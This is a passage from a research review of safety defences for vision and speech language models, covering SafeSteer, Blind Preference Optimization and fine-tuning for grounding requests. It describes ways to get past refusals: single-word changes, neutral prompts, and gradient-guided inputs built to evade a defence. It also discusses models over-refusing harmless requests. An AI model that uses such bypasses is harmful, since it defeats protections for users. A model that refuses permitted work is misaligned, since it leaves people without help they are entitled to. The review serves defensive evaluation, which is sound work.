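| Qwen3-VL, caption | 13.20 | 2.85 | 21.15 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, SafeSteer | 0.60 | 0.69 | 11.29 | 56.0 |

SafeSteer was clearly better on the two Qwen models, but its results on LLaVA were mixed. The paper reports an average gain of 33.4%, but that figure matches a single result, the drop from 35.20% to 1.80% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The MM-Vet scores are less reliable evidence. The probe was developed using harmless examples from MM-Vet, which may have helped SafeSteer on that test. The fall to 16.1 with captions is also surprising, because Gou and colleagues found their defence barely changed LLaVA's score. Qwen2.5-VL may have flagged many of its harmless answers, or the two implementations may differ.

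SafeSteer needs the hidden states of candidate tokens during generation. It generated 93 tokens per second, compared with 98 for the undefended Qwen2.5-VL and 29 for the caption defence. The tests covered only text and images.

### Training on harmful images and the words around them

Developers can also change the model itself by training it on harmful multimodal requests. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a dataset of these requests from written conversations in which people had chosen the safer of two answers. It replaces something named in each request with a picture of it, which gives 5,392 examples for training and 275 for testing.

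They started with ten harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5 handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one. In one pair, the user asks how to take the items in the picture across a border, and the picture shows either drugs or a suitcase. LLaVA's share of correct responses fell by 50% after the swap, because it refused requests that were now harmless. The model had apparently reacted to the wording and given too little weight to the picture.

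Ten requests are too few to estimate how common this is. LLaVA had also received no dedicated multimodal safety training at that point, so the researchers suspect the behavior came from its language model. But safety training can create similar behavior. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that models learned to associate particular words with refusing or answering, and that changing a single word could get past a refusal.

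Blind Preference Optimization tries to make the model look at the image. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer $y_w$ over a rejected one $y_l$. DPO scores an answer $y$ to a request $x$ by how much more likely training has made it:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. The blind method adds a second comparison, with the answer $y_b$ that the original model gives when it can't see the image. The loss for each example is

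$$-\ln \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The second term assumes that the blind answer is worse than the preferred one. This can be wrong if the text alone makes the harm obvious, because the blind answer may then be a perfectly good refusal.

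On the 275 test requests, the share of safe answers rose from 61% to 82% with DPO and to 89% with the blind method. Training with the second term alone left the share at 61%, so the blind answers helped only when combined with the human choices.

Results on MM-SafetyBench raise doubts about whether the method made LLaVA attend more to images. It cut the attack success rate from 77.1% to 58.0% for written requests, but only from 45.4% to 42.5% for requests with generated pictures. When the image contained harmful words, ordinary DPO did slightly better than the blind method. Li and colleagues don't report repeating the harmless-image test after training, which would have shown directly whether the refusals still depended on wording.

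Safety training on one combination of modalities may not protect a model against attacks that use others. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on two image safety datasets and compared the results with ReGap. The success rate of video attacks rose from 65.6% before training to 72.8% with one dataset and 88.6% with the other. On Omni-SafetyBench, attacks succeeded an average of 36.1% of the time against the better of the two trained models, compared with 20.8% for ReGap. However, Guo and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from each dataset, and one of them has more than 100,000, so the comparison doesn't show what full training could achieve.

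### A repair that also tests social bias

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about an image with grounding requests, which ask the model to point to something in it. Models refused harmful grounding requests much less often than harmful questions. The paper reports that fine-tuning improved safety on both, limited unnecessary refusals and preserved the ability to locate objects. Its evaluation of the fine-tuning included social bias.

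Of the 15,401 harmful items in the evaluation, 14,578 come from BBQ-V, a dataset about social bias. Because these items count as harmful, the test seems to score refusal as the right response. Refusal is useful when a user asks the model to pick out the criminal in a photo of two strangers, but the test doesn't measure whether the model helps different groups equally well.

The difference matters because many biased decisions don't involve a harmful request. If a teacher asks which of two students to recommend, refusing to answer avoids a biased choice but doesn't help the teacher. Refusing to answer a spoken medical question would also make the service worse. To show that a repair reduces this kind of bias, researchers would have to vary the face or voice, as in the matched-guise tests, and compare the answers from before and after the repair.

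### How does repair compare with segregation?

The table shows what these studies tested. The last column covers comparisons between a repair and a segregated design on the same model.

| | Repair | Segregation | Same-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on one input | Tested | Tested | Tested, for images |
| Compositional harm | Untested as a separate category | Tested for some designs | None in these studies |
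| Social bias | Tested through refusals | Net effect untested | None in these studies |
| Ordinary performance | Tested | Tested | Tested, for images |
| Adaptive attacks | Untested | Tested for some designs | None in these studies |

For attacks on one input, the comparison in SafeSteer favours repair on newer models, but its segregated design was a 2024 caption defence that still shows the model the image first. A system that always converts images to text might do better or worse. For speech, none of these repair studies included a cascade built on the same language model, although that is the obvious alternative.

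*Compositional harm.* A joint model can consider both inputs, but strengthening refusal helps only if the model recognises the danger. A model that doesn't connect a rooftop photo with a risk of suicide may have no refusal signal to strengthen. OmniSteer is tested on HoliSafe, which covers every combination of safe and unsafe images and text, but the paper reports only one refusal rate for all of them. The harmless-image test by Li and colleagues would be a better basis for future work, since it keeps the words the same and changes whether the pair is harmful.

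Repairs based on refusal leave a person's face and voice available to the model. Converting images and audio to text can remove these cues, but the conversion may make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Neither approach has an established advantage in reducing social bias.

A model can score well on general tests and still refuse harmless requests. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three add-on defences and found that the two that stopped the most attacks also made models refuse far more harmless requests. Repairs inside the model face the same trade-off, as OmniSteer's results on harmless speech show. Unlike late fusion, though, they leave the model able to answer questions that require combining several inputs.

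*Adaptive attacks.* None of the papers on OmniSteer, ReGap, SafeSteer or the blind method reports testing its repair against an attack designed to defeat it. Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to design inputs that don't trigger ReGap's stronger correction. An attacker with the model's parameters could search for such an input by following gradients, much as the adaptive attack on FlowGuard tried to stay below FlowGuard's threshold. A model's existing refusals can also weaken without such a search. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), a neutral prompt lowered the refusal rates of all five models tested, including Qwen3.5.
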